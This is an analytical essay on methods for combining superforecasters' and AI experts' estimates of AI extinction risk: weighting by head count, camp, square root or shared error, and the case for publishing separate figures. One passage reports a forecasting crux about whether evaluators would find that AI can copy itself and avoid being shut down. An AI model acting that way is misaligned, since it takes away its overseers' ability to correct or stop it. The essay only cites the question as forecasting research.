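An analyst who has no idea what ρ is can still limit the damage. If W* is the best weight for one of two camps and the analyst uses W instead, the error variance rises by the fraction

(W − W*)²/(W*(1 − W*))

For the tournament's camps, equal weights raise the variance by up to 34%, when ρ is zero, and head-count weights raise it by up to 25%, when ρ is one. Weights proportional to the square root of camp size (64% and 36%) never raise it by more than 7.3%, and no other fixed weights have a smaller worst case. The square-root weights give an estimate of 0.81%.

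Another method from medical statistics leads to the same weights but does not involve shared error. In *Edgington's Combination Method for Two-Study Meta-Analysis*, Pawel, Fontana and colleagues (2026) study a procedure that adds the two studies' p-values. Its central estimate weights each study by the inverse of its standard error, so if a camp's standard error is σ/√n_g, its weight is proportional to √n_g. The confidence intervals are wider when the studies disagree, and they contained both studies' estimates in all 1,226 two-study analyses that Pawel's team examined.

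Square-root weights are a hedge, and the 7.3% limit holds only if both camps have the same τ² and σ². They can also be manipulated to some extent, since a camp that splits in half or doubles its size with like-minded recruits gains about 41% more influence relative to the others.

### Estimating the shared error from two camps

It would be better to estimate τ² from the forecasts. Individual error alone produces some gap between two camps, and a larger gap points to shared error. For two trials with results y_1 and y_2, Friede's team gives the standard estimate as

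τ² = ((y_1 − y_2)² − s_1² − s_2²)/2,

with negative values set to zero. The tournament's medians are 2.09 apart in log odds. With individual errors of standard deviation 4, the medians' sampling variances are about 0.29 and 0.87, because the median of a sample from a bell curve varies more than its average. The formula then gives τ² = 1.6, and the superforecasters' weight comes out at 57%.

That figure is nearly useless on its own because two camps give only one difference, which leaves one degree of freedom for estimating a variance. A 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0 to about 47, and a shared error of 47 in log odds would multiply the odds by more than 10²⁰. The gap between the camps is therefore consistent with every row of the table above.

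Such estimates can be badly wrong. Friede and colleagues simulated pairs of trials with a true τ of 0.5, which they class as substantial. The estimate was zero 29% of the time with 100 patients in each trial, and 47% of the time with 25. An analyst who trusted those zeros would have weighted the trials by size alone. Methods that allow for the uncertainty in τ can instead give intervals that are too wide. In an example from Pawel's team, two trials both show clearly that antibiotics help a sore throat, but one standard method gives a confidence interval from −17.90 to 12.46 for the log odds ratio, which includes enormous benefit and enormous harm.

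Friede's team recommends a Bayesian approach, in which the analyst states in advance which values of τ are plausible and then averages over them. For log odds ratios in medicine, they use two bell curves cut off at zero, one with scale 0.5 and one with scale 1. In the tournament, the first curve gives the superforecasters about 68% of the weight on average and produces an estimate of 0.74%. The second gives them about 63% and produces an estimate of 0.83%. Pawel and colleagues warn that results from two studies depend strongly on the choice of curve. The scale of 0.5 reflects how much treatment effects usually vary from trial to trial, and nobody has a comparable record of how much groups of forecasters differ on human extinction.

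Having more groups would reduce the risk of estimating that groups don't vary when they do. *Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies* (2025) finds that using results for subgroups within each trial reduces this risk for variation between trials. Dividing forecasters into smaller groups might also reduce it, but only if each new group has some error that the others don't share.

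Resolved questions are probably a better source, because each one gives another measurement of both camps' errors. If most superforecasters were too low on one question and too high on the next, their errors are correlated even though the camp has no consistent bias. The result is hard to apply to forecasts for 2100, because people may share few errors about next year's benchmark scores but many about extinction, where they have no feedback to correct a common assumption.

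### Errors the weights can't remove

The formula assumes that the camps' shared errors are unrelated to each other. If they have covariance c, the best weight on the first of two camps is

W_1 = (V_2 − c)/(V_1 + V_2 − 2c)

An error common to everybody therefore doesn't affect the choice of weights. Equal weights are favoured when errors are more strongly correlated within camps than across them. Suppose the within-camp correlation is 0.20. If the correlation across camps is zero, the superforecasters' best weight is 52%, as in the table. If it is 0.15, their weight is 57%, and if it is 0.19, their weight is 66%. Both of the tournament's camps underestimated AI progress, so the correlation across camps is unlikely to be zero, and a supporter of equal weights has to point to errors that members of one camp share but the other camp does not make.

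No weighting can remove an error that both camps share. The forecasts don't show the error either, because it moves both camps together and leaves the gap between them unchanged. A confidence interval based on that gap will be too narrow.

Agreement within a camp is easy to misread because the spread of its members' answers is evidence about σ² but not τ². Suppose the 29 AI experts had all read one influential report and gave answers with a standard deviation of only 0.5, while the superforecasters' answers still had a standard deviation of 4. An analyst who assumed no shared error and weighted each camp by its apparent precision would give the experts 95% of the weight. If each camp's members shared an error with a standard deviation of 1, the best weight for the experts would be 54%.

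The most important assumption is that τ² is the same in every camp. Suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in one camp and 1.5 in the other, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 4 in both. If the superforecasters have the smaller shared error, their best weight is 87% and the merged estimate for extinction by 2100 is 0.50%. If the AI experts have the smaller shared error, the superforecasters' best weight is 25% and the merged estimate is 1.8%. Both results lie outside the range of 0.64% to 1.07% between the head-count and equal-camp estimates. Which camp is more prone to shared error can therefore matter much more than how many people are in each, and past accuracy offers some evidence of which camp that is.

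### Bayesian models with groups of experts

Fuller models treat the forecasts as data. A decision-maker begins with her own view of the question, specifies how experts' answers relate to the truth and to one another, and updates by Bayes' rule. Experts can then differ in accuracy, bias and overconfidence, and each pair can have its own correlation, but the decision-maker has to supply many quantities. The review *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) lists correlated experts among the field's major challenges and finds no established theory of how to combine opinions.

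A hierarchical model shortens the list by assuming that experts in the same group resemble one another. *Combining Expert Opinions in Prior Elicitation* (Albert, Donnet and colleagues, 2012) proposed a general version that allows for several sources of variation and for dependence between experts. Its two applications were the risk from *Listeria* bacteria in food, with variation within and between experts, and the time doctoral students take to submit their theses, which needed three levels of variation.

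Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, extended the approach to one-off events, such as extinction. For a continuous quantity, their model draws each expert's central estimate from a bell curve around the group's mean, draws the group's mean from another around an overall mean, and places the decision-maker's prior on the overall mean. If the variances are known and the prior is very vague, the groups again get the weights 1/(τ² + σ²/n_g). The model also estimates the variances, so a group whose members disagree widely loses some influence. The team says it included the group level partly to stop the larger subgroups from dominating.

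In tests on 45 past studies, the version for continuous quantities, with standard settings, beat both equal weighting of experts and a well-known method that weights experts by their answers to test questions. That is encouraging, but those studies had answers to check against, and the decision-maker's assumptions will matter more when there are only two groups.

Wilson's team also proposes grouping experts by their reasoning. In the procedure they build on, experts write down their reasons and read one another's anonymously over several rounds, and the analyst then forms the groups. For AI risk, this would put a superforecaster and a machine learning researcher in the same group if both relied on the same argument about, for example, how hard it is to kill everyone. Such groups match the likely source of shared error more closely than groups based on job titles do. But people who reason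 alike often give similar estimates, so the analyst could end up grouping people by opinion, with the drawbacks already described.

### Discounting near-copies without fixed camps

Another approach needs no list of groups. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) use the distances between items to set weights, so that items close together share weight. They mainly apply this to benchmarks that combine many tests of an AI model, where several nearly identical tests would otherwise dominate the score. They require every item to keep some weight, similar items to get similar weights, and adding a near-copy to reduce the weights only of items close to it. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) applies a related idea to AI systems trained on human preferences. In its example, three alternatives have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375, and adding a near-copy of the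 third splits that alternative's weight while barely changing the other two.

In *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) pick a distance threshold and connect all items that are closer than that. Items with exactly the same connections form a class, and every class gets the same total weight, split equally among its members. The authors repeat this for all thresholds up to some maximum and average the results. At each threshold, the rule is equal-camp weighting, with the camps determined by the distances between items.

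To see what it would do in the tournament, suppose that members of different camps are at distance 1, members of the same camp are at distance d, and the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Below d nobody has a connection, so each person is a class and the weights are a head count. Above d each camp is one class, and the weights are equal. The average is

superforecasters' weight = 50% + d × 25.2%

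If members of a camp are a tenth as far apart as members of different camps, the superforecasters get 53% of the weight. If they are half as far apart, the superforecasters get 63%, close to what the square-root rule gives them.

This weighting largely avoids the earlier problem with splitting and recruitment. There are no camps to split, and there is a limit to the influence someone can gain by adding near-copies, however many they add. It would suit the 241 language models that answered a question about existential risk. An analyst wouldn't have to choose between one vote per model and one vote per developer, because variants of the same model would share a vote and a developer's really different models would keep more of their own weight.

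The weights then depend on the measure of distance between forecasters, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave to the user. The obvious measure, similarity between forecasts, is a bad one because it would treat ten people who independently arrived at 3% as copies of one another. A single person with a wild answer could then count for as much as all ten. Training, sources, employers and past errors would be better measures, though someone would still have to decide how far apart two people are if they share a field but not an employer.

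### When the camps hold different evidence

All these methods assume that the camps disagree because of mistakes, which averaging helps to cancel. But the camps may disagree because each knows something the other doesn't. In that case, averaging is the wrong way to combine their estimates, whatever the weights.

*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) gives the example of two well-calibrated doctors. One sees only a patient's scan, the other sees only a blood test, and each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90%. Someone who saw both results would be more confident than either doctor, but any average of the two estimates, including the median, is 90%.

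When two camps hold different evidence, averaging their forecasts can understate the risk that the combined evidence supports. Suppose both start from a 10% chance of some disaster, or odds of 1 to 9. Superforecasters study the history of similar technologies, and AI experts study the systems themselves. Each camp finds evidence that is three times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it isn't, so each multiplies its odds by 3 and reports 3 to 9, or 25%. Any weighted average of the two forecasts is also 25%. But if the two bodies of evidence are independent given the outcome, a person who had both would multiply the odds by 9 to get 9 to 9, or 50%.

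In log odds, with L_0 for the common starting point, the rule is

merged = L_1 + L_2 − L_0

The formula gives both camps full weight and subtracts L_0 so that the starting point isn't counted twice. It doesn't include camp sizes because, if every member of a camp has the same evidence and reads it correctly, one member's forecast is as good as the camp's average.

Kahn's model covers the cases in between. For two equally accurate and well-calibrated sources whose forecasts have correlation r given the outcome, it gives each source's shift in log odds from the starting point a weight of 1/(1 + r). The shifts add in full when r = 0, and the result is the average of the log odds when r = 1. At r = 0.5, the two camps that both say 25% merge to about 33%. Correlation has the same effect when the forecasts differ. Starting from 50%, forecasts of 70% and 80% merge to 90% if they are independent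 and to 76% if r is 0.95.

For the tournament, the obstacle is the starting point. Merging 0.38% and 3% as fully separate evidence gives these results:

| Common starting point | Merged estimate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 10.5% |

If the starting estimate is 10%, each camp's evidence lowers it, so combining the evidence lowers it further. Both camps' evidence raises the estimate if it starts at 0.1%. An average stays too close to the starting point, so it can be too high as easily as too low. Nobody knows what starting point the participants had in mind, or whether they had the same one. The choice of starting point changes the estimate by a factor of about 100, while switching from a head count to equal weights for the camps changes the odds by a factor of 1.7.

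The camps' evidence may also have overlapped considerably, since they had the same background reading and spent part of the tournament exchanging arguments. Satopää notes that averages can work well when forecasters rely on very similar information. His result also assumes that forecasters use their evidence accurately, or that their mistakes are centred on zero, which is hard to take for granted in forecasts of extinction.

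An analyst often can't tell from forecasts alone which evidence the forecasters share. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) shows that one extra question is sometimes enough to find out. In its example, the quantity to estimate is the sum of several independent signals, each with an expected value of zero. Every forecaster sees one private signal and one that all of them see. If the common signal is 1 and two forecasters' private signals are 2 and −1, they report 3 and 0. Averaging the reports gives 1.5 and adding them gives 3, but the true sum is 2. If the analyst also asks the first forecaster to predict the second's report, she answers 1, because she knows the common signal and expects the second's private signal to be zero. The analyst can then subtract 1 from each report to recover the private signals, and add them to the common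 signal to get 2.

The tournament's organisers asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, though for scoring rather than for this purpose. The method would be harder to apply to those answers than to the example, because Frongillo and colleagues assume that all forecasters know how the signals are distributed, including which kinds of evidence the others have. A superforecaster who guesses that AI experts will say 5% may be drawing on evidence the two groups share, or may only know the experts' reputation for worry.

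## The case for not merging the camps

Every method described so far produces a single number. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament and runs LEAP, usually doesn't combine the groups. Its announcement of the tournament results put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% for the median expert and 9% for the median superforecaster, and gave no joint figure. Hadshar likewise lists the two camps' medians separately, with the number of respondents beside each. A more recent study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), compares five groups: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public.

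Even so, the institute does some merging. LEAP's "median expert" combines four professions, and the 20% above pools specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate and biology. The institute also took the median of all participants when it checked the tournament's short-range forecasts against what happened. So the disagreement is about how far to merge, and whether that should include merging superforecasters with experts.

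### Ezra Karger's reasons

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave his reasons in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Luisa Rodriguez asked which group he had been inclined to trust before he saw the results. He didn't pick one, but said that he had fairly strong beliefs of his own about these risks and that the report hadn't changed them much. He then made the familiar case for trusting superforecasters, based on their record, and for trusting experts, based on their knowledge of a fast-changing field.

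Karger acknowledged that someone might put some weight on each camp and end up in the middle, but he pushed back against this because it suggests that the truth lies between the camps. The tournament medians for extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% and 3%, and any weighted average of them falls within that range. Karger thinks the right answer could be below or above it.

Estimates of AI risk could be too high because people may be unable to tell 1% from one in a million, and nobody can test whether they can. An event with a one-in-a-billion chance will almost certainly not happen, so forecasters who say 1% and those who say one in a million will both look right. The survey of the public suggests that the problem is serious, since changing the presentation cut the median by several orders of magnitude.

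The experts' estimate could be higher than the tournament found, because the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Karger gives this little weight, since the experts' answers resemble those in earlier surveys. He suspects the opposite bias among superforecasters, because three of them told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong. If both effects are real, the tournament understated the gap between the two groups.

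These are good reasons not to mistake a merged number for the truth, but weaker reasons to publish two numbers, because a reader who sees 0.38% and 3% side by side will probably still assume the answer is somewhere in between.

Karger also wants the forecasts to serve as a public baseline, and separate figures are clearly better for this. He compares the forecasts to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has tracked expectations about inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. With a baseline, people in a policy debate could say whether they are more or less worried than a known group, and researchers could follow how beliefs change.

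A merged series hides differences in how much each camp's forecasts change. Between LEAP's first and eighth waves, the expected impact of AI by 2040 rose by 0.39 levels among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The merged rise is 0.22 if the three camps are weighted equally and about 0.10 if they are weighted by the panel's overall head counts. Neither figure shows that the rise among superforecasters was more than five times the rise among the public.

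### What a merged number leaves out

Weighting the camps equally and averaging in log odds merges the tournament's two medians into 1.07%. Two camps that both estimated 1.07% would give the same result, as would one camp at 0.1% and another at 10.5%. Readers can't tell from the merged number whether the camps agree or are so far apart that deciding which one to believe is almost the only thing that matters. Hadshar writes that the conclusions one should draw from the tournament depend substantially on which group one expects to be more accurate, along with one's prior views about how soon advanced AI will arrive.

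Some people also object that a merged figure may be a view nobody holds, which is only partly true of the tournament. Neither camp's median is near the merged figure of 1.07%, but individual answers were so spread out that the median of all participants' forecasts was about 1%, so quite a few people must have been close to it. The objection is stronger when the groups are far apart and fairly uniform. In the institute's later adversarial collaboration, the worried group was at about 25% and the sceptical group at 0.1%. The midpoint in log odds is 1.8%, which both groups would presumably reject.

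Separate figures also let readers apply whatever weights they find plausible, whereas nobody can recover the two medians from 1.07%. The exception is a weighted median, which can only be calculated from the individual answers, so an organiser who wants readers to be able to check it has to publish those too.

Karger advises people who use the forecasts to run their analysis with each camp's number in turn. If the conclusion stays the same, it doesn't matter which camp they trust, but if it changes, they should be less sure of it. His example is *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Matt Clancy's study of whether the benefits of scientific progress outweigh the dangers. Clancy treats the tournament's forecasts as the best available evidence on future biological catastrophes, while warning that they may be wrong. Rodriguez, who had also interviewed Clancy, said that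 his results differed a great deal depending on which camp's forecasts he used. Clancy couldn't have found that out if the institute had published only a merged forecast.

Sometimes the weighting of the camps doesn't affect the conclusion. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 extra researchers, among different existential risks. Hadshar reports that both camps gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ by a factor of eight. No weighting of the camps would therefore change the top priority for someone making a small grant. The camps agreed less on how to spend $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing yet on avoiding catastrophe. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and put AI second.

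A drawback of separate figures is that people can quote the one they like. In the comments under the institute's announcement, one reader says they often see the median AI expert's estimate used as evidence for taking AI risk seriously. A merged number is harder to abuse this way, although whoever merges the camps can still choose the weights.

### Are the estimates worth using at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, raise a more basic objection in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a trustworthy probability comes from either a record of similar past events or a well-tested theory, and that extinction from AI has neither. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and nobody can measure how good that judgement is for an event like this. Narayanan and Kapoor also think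 that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they reject cost-benefit calculations based on such probabilities and recommend making society more resilient instead.

The tournament's results give them some support. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risk, so the track record so far doesn't show whose estimate to believe. Waiting won't help much either. Astral Codex Ten asks who will have been right if AI hasn't killed everyone by 2100. The superforecasters' median estimate implies a 99.62% chance of survival, and the AI experts' implies 97%. By Bayes' rule, survival would multiply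 the odds in favour of the superforecasters' figure by 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely to be right would end up 50.7% confident in the superforecasters'.

Narayanan also co-authored the first LEAP paper, but this conflicts with his objections less than it may seem. Murphy and colleagues set up the panel to collect precise, falsifiable forecasts, such as AI's share of US electricity use in 2030, which can eventually be checked against what happened. The panel's later question about an AI catastrophe by 2100 is much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor object to.

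If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, printing the camps' estimates separately is no real improvement, because two unreliable numbers are no better a guide to policy than one. Their alternative works well for measures worth taking at any plausible level of risk. It is less helpful for a costly measure that would be worthwhile at 3% and wasteful at 0.38%. They would presumably say that people who want such a measure have to justify it some other way. That is a reasonable political principle, but in practice it means the government acts as though the risk were low.

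### A rule with a 1% threshold

Rodriguez raised with Karger a version of the main difficulty with not merging the camps: people sometimes have to pick a number, and those who won't work out their own have to defer to somebody.

Suppose a government adopts the rule "act if extinction risk by 2100 exceeds 1%" and uses the tournament's estimates of the risk from AI. Averaging log odds gives 0.64% if every respondent counts equally, so the government does not act. The result is 1.07% if the camps count equally, so it acts. If the government doesn't merge the camps, it has separate estimates of 0.38% and 3% and must still decide whether to act.

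Whatever it does implies a weight. The log odds of 1% are −4.595, and the merged estimate equals 1% when the superforecasters' weight is

(4.595 − 3.476) ÷ (5.569 − 3.476) = 0.535

A government that does nothing implicitly gives superforecasters more than 53.5% of the weight. Rules that seem to avoid weights also imply them. "Act only if both camps' estimates are above 1%" leaves the decision entirely to the less worried camp, and "act if either camp's estimate is above 1%" leaves it to the more worried one.

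The break-even weight depends on the formula. If an official believes that one of the two figures is correct but isn't sure which, her estimate of the risk is the chance that the superforecasters are right times 0.38%, plus the chance that the AI experts are right times 3%. This average of probabilities exceeds 1% unless she is more than 76% confident in the superforecasters. The head-count weight of 75.2% is just below that and gives 1.03%, so with this formula the government acts under both weightings. An official who treats the weights as degrees of trust therefore has a reason to average probabilities, at least for this decision.

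She also needs the separate estimates to see how much she could lose by choosing wrongly. A 1% threshold makes sense if the precaution uses up 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100. Doing nothing then gives up an expected 2 units if the AI experts are right, about three times the 0.62 that acting wastes if the superforecasters are right. Both losses are far larger than the 0.07 units she would expect to gain by acting at the merged risk of 1.07%, so the merged figure makes the decision look less important than it is.

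The result in this example depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.1%, both camps would favour acting, and at 5%, neither would. The government has to weight the camps only when its threshold lies between their estimates.

### Publishing the whole range of weights

A researcher can keep the camps separate and still help readers who need one number by reporting each camp's estimate and size, along with the merged result for every possible weight. The table shows these figures for the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, based on estimates from 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts.

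| Superforecasters' weight | Averaging log odds | Averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (superforecasters alone) | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| 90% | 0.47% | 0.64% |
| 75% (head count) | 0.64% | 1.03% |
| 50% (equal camps) | 1.07% | 1.69% |
| 25% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 0% (AI experts alone) | 3% | 3% |

Readers can calculate the merged estimate for other weights themselves. Each ten percentage points of weight moved from superforecasters to AI experts raises the merged odds by 23% when averaging log odds, and raises the merged probability by 0.26 percentage points when averaging probabilities. Someone who can't decide between weights of 60% and 70% will see that the choice makes little difference.

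The top and bottom rows do not form a confidence interval, for the reasons Karger gives. The table also presupposes the division into two camps. With four camps there are three weights to choose, and no short table can cover every combination, so a researcher would have to print the four estimates and a few sensible weightings.

Who is counted in each camp can also determine the decision, regardless of the weights. Among the fifth of each camp that best predicted other people's forecasts, both medians are far below the 1% threshold, so no weighting of the two would lead the government to act.

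## Why the camps disagree, and what that implies for their weight

Each way of weighting superforecasters and AI experts suits a different explanation of why they disagree. Some explanations favour giving the two camps unequal weight, or not averaging their estimates at all.

| Why the camps disagree | What one would expect to see | Weighting it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Individual noise | Camp medians differ no more than chance allows | Head count |
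| A bias in each camp, about equally large | Members of a camp miss in the same direction | Nearly equal camps |
| Different evidence | Estimates converge once the camps exchange it | None: combine the evidence instead of averaging |
| Different skill | One camp scores better on resolved questions | More weight on the better camp |
| Different worldviews | The gap survives long discussion, and people divide by assumptions more than by job | Weights on the worldviews, or separate estimates |

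Several of these are probably true at once. What matters for the weights is how much of the gap each one accounts for.

### Noise in individual answers

The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of everyone's short-range forecasts improved scores by about one standard deviation, which is good evidence that individual forecasts are noisy. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the median beat roughly 84% of the contributors, which would be very unlikely if they had all made the same mistakes.

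People within a camp also disagree with each other about extinction far more than the camps do. In 2026, Karger and colleagues found the same pattern in forecasts of AI's economic effects. But chance alone would rarely produce a gap as wide as the one between the camps' medians, and even a modest error shared within each camp would cancel the advantage of a head count. The case for a head count therefore depends on how far one can rule out explanations for the gap other than chance.

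### Four months of argument

The disagreement would be easiest to resolve if it came from different evidence, because people can tell each other what they know. The tournament's organisers rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. If each camp had known something important that the other didn't, four months of discussion should have brought their estimates closer together, but Karger reported "minimal convergence of beliefs" in the tournament.

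Participants offered several explanations in online comments after the results came out. Superforecasters and experts had already been forecasting for months by the time they met, and no rule required them to post in the shared discussions. One participant said they had steadily lost motivation. Another thought written comment threads were a bad format for such complicated questions and had wanted to set up calls. The participant who first blamed fatigue believed other causes mattered more, such as experts' tendency to overrate these risks and superforecasters' tendency to underrate them. The same person wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

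These explanations affect the weights differently. If people were too tired to exchange what they knew, each camp may still hold evidence that the other lacks, and any average of their estimates could be far off. If they did exchange it and still held to their views, the disagreement is more likely to come from bias or different starting assumptions.

The organisers leaned towards the second reading. They noticed that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not near ones, and overestimated how worried others were. The organisers thought people behave this way when they look for evidence that confirms their beliefs and no result will embarrass them soon.

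### Eight weeks with the strongest opponents

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, was a better test of the fatigue explanation. It reports the results of an "adversarial collaboration", a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The organisers recruited 11 people sceptical about the risk from AI and 11 concerned about it, and the project ran in April and May 2023.

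The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Participants spent eight weeks reading background material, forecasting, and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

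From start to end, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg's team found moderate evidence against the idea that the disagreement persisted because people hadn't engaged properly or didn't understand each other. Astral Codex Ten had suggested that many tournament participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and needed more time with them. The 22 participants in Rosenberg's study had that time, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but their views hardly changed.

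The team also looked for facts that might settle the disagreement by 2030. They asked participants to propose "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the main risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, leaving about 95% of the disagreement in place.

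Part of this result was unavoidable. The Forecasting Research Institute points out in its summary of the project that if a single question could be expected to close most of a disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less. But the sides also wanted to know different things, so progress on one side's questions would often not change the other side's views. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways.

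Evidence could change the views of many participants in both groups. For at least half of each group, the answer to some question was at least 5–10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe happens. As an illustration, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a concerned person at 25% who would drop to 6.2% if an event with a 20% chance happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic at 1%, also considering an event with a 20% chance, would rise to 3.4% if it happened and drop to 0.41% if it didn't. If the two events are independent, there is a 4% chance that both happen and the two people almost agree, and a 64% chance that neither happens and they end up further apart than they began.

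All this makes it hard to believe that the camps mainly hold different evidence, at least of a kind people can put into words. Some knowledge is harder to pass on, such as a researcher's feel for how quickly a technique is improving. But an analyst who wanted to add the camps' evidence together, instead of averaging their forecasts, would need a reason to think the camps still hadn't shared much of it.

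### When both camps have eleven members

With 11 people on each side, counting every respondent equally and weighting the camps equally both give each person 1/22 of the weight. If each side is represented by its final median, the merged estimate is 1.7% when averaging log odds and 10% when averaging probabilities, so the choice of scale still changes the answer by a factor of six.

A median of all 22 answers would be fragile. If the two sides' answers don't overlap, the median falls between the answers of the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group. If those two people said 1% and 8%, the median would by convention be the halfway point, 4.5%, which nobody forecast. Adding a typical sceptic would lower it to 1%, and adding a typical concerned participant would raise it to 8%.

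The camps are equal in size partly because of how the organisers defined them. They chose people for their opinions, and the sceptical side consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Sorting the same 22 people by credentials gives nine superforecasters and 13 experts. If everyone held the median view of their original side, the head-count estimate in log odds would stay at 1.7%. The equal-camp estimate would fall to 1.1%, because the two sceptical experts would lower the expert camp's average.

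Neither figure represents the views of any wider group. The concerned participants came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the broader effective altruism community.

### Which camp forecasts better?

If one camp were clearly more skilled, it would deserve more weight whatever its size. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute summarised the result as "overall performance parity" between superforecasters and domain experts. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If scores in each group followed a bell curve, a random member of the most accurate group would beat a random member of the least accurate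 about 55% of the time.

Members of the public did much worse. The educated sample that the institute used for comparison scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, a gap ten times as large. The scores therefore give some support for excluding the public from a head count, or giving them less weight, but almost none for favouring one of the two main camps in general.

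AI progress was an exception. The table gives the probability each camp assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level Olympiad score, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
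| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Bayes' rule can turn these figures into a measure of how much to trust each camp. The experts gave each result between about two and four times the probability that superforecasters did, and multiplying the four ratios gives 65. Someone who at first trusted the two camps equally on AI progress would then put about 98% of their trust in the experts. That is far too much, because the four results were hardly independent. They all reflect AI improving faster than people expected. Treating them as one surprise of average size gives a ratio of 2.8, which would put 74% of the trust in the experts.

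The superforecasters came closer on climate technology, though both camps were too optimistic. The next table shows how the two weightings would have done, using each camp's central forecast. It assumes three superforecasters for every AI expert on the AI results, and 89 superforecasters and nine climate experts on the other two questions.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Head count | Equal camps | Outcome |
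|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability given to the four AI results | 9.7% | 24.6% | 13.4% | 17.2% | All four happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 ($ per kg) | 4.50 | 3.50 | 4.41 | 4.00 | 7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, 2024 (million tonnes) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Weighting the camps equally does better on AI and counting every respondent does better on climate, simply because in each case the better rule moves the estimate towards the camp that happened to be more accurate. In every row, the error that both camps share is larger than the difference between the rules.

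Nobody appears to have scored an equal-camp median against a head-count median on all the resolved questions, which would be the proper version of this test. The institute's summary scores only the median of all participants. Anyone could calculate the equal-camp score from the tournament's public data, but the result might not settle much. If all the experts form one camp, the camps are almost the same size and the two medians are nearly equal. If only the specialists on each question count as experts, some camps have as few as nine members, and a few questions about closely related events would dominate the comparison on AI.

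Participants' short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-range risk, so even if one group had clearly forecast better in the short range, that would not settle how to weight the groups on extinction. Giving more weight to accurate individuals would probably not move the merged estimate much in either direction, and the experts' better results on benchmarks do not measure how accurate their extinction estimates are.

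The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the result favours the experts by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, it favours the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99/0.91), so the superforecasters would need many such results to build an equally strong case.

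### Biases that members share

AI experts and climate experts each expected faster progress in their own field than superforecasters did. The AI experts were closer to the truth than the superforecasters, but the climate experts were further from it. This pattern suggests a bias that the scores alone would miss. Specialists may tend to expect a lot from their own field, or superforecasters may tend to expect little change. If both biases exist, they partly cancel when an analyst averages the camps, which favours nearly equal weights. But a handful of questions can't show how large such biases are, let alone whether they carry over to forecasts of extinction.

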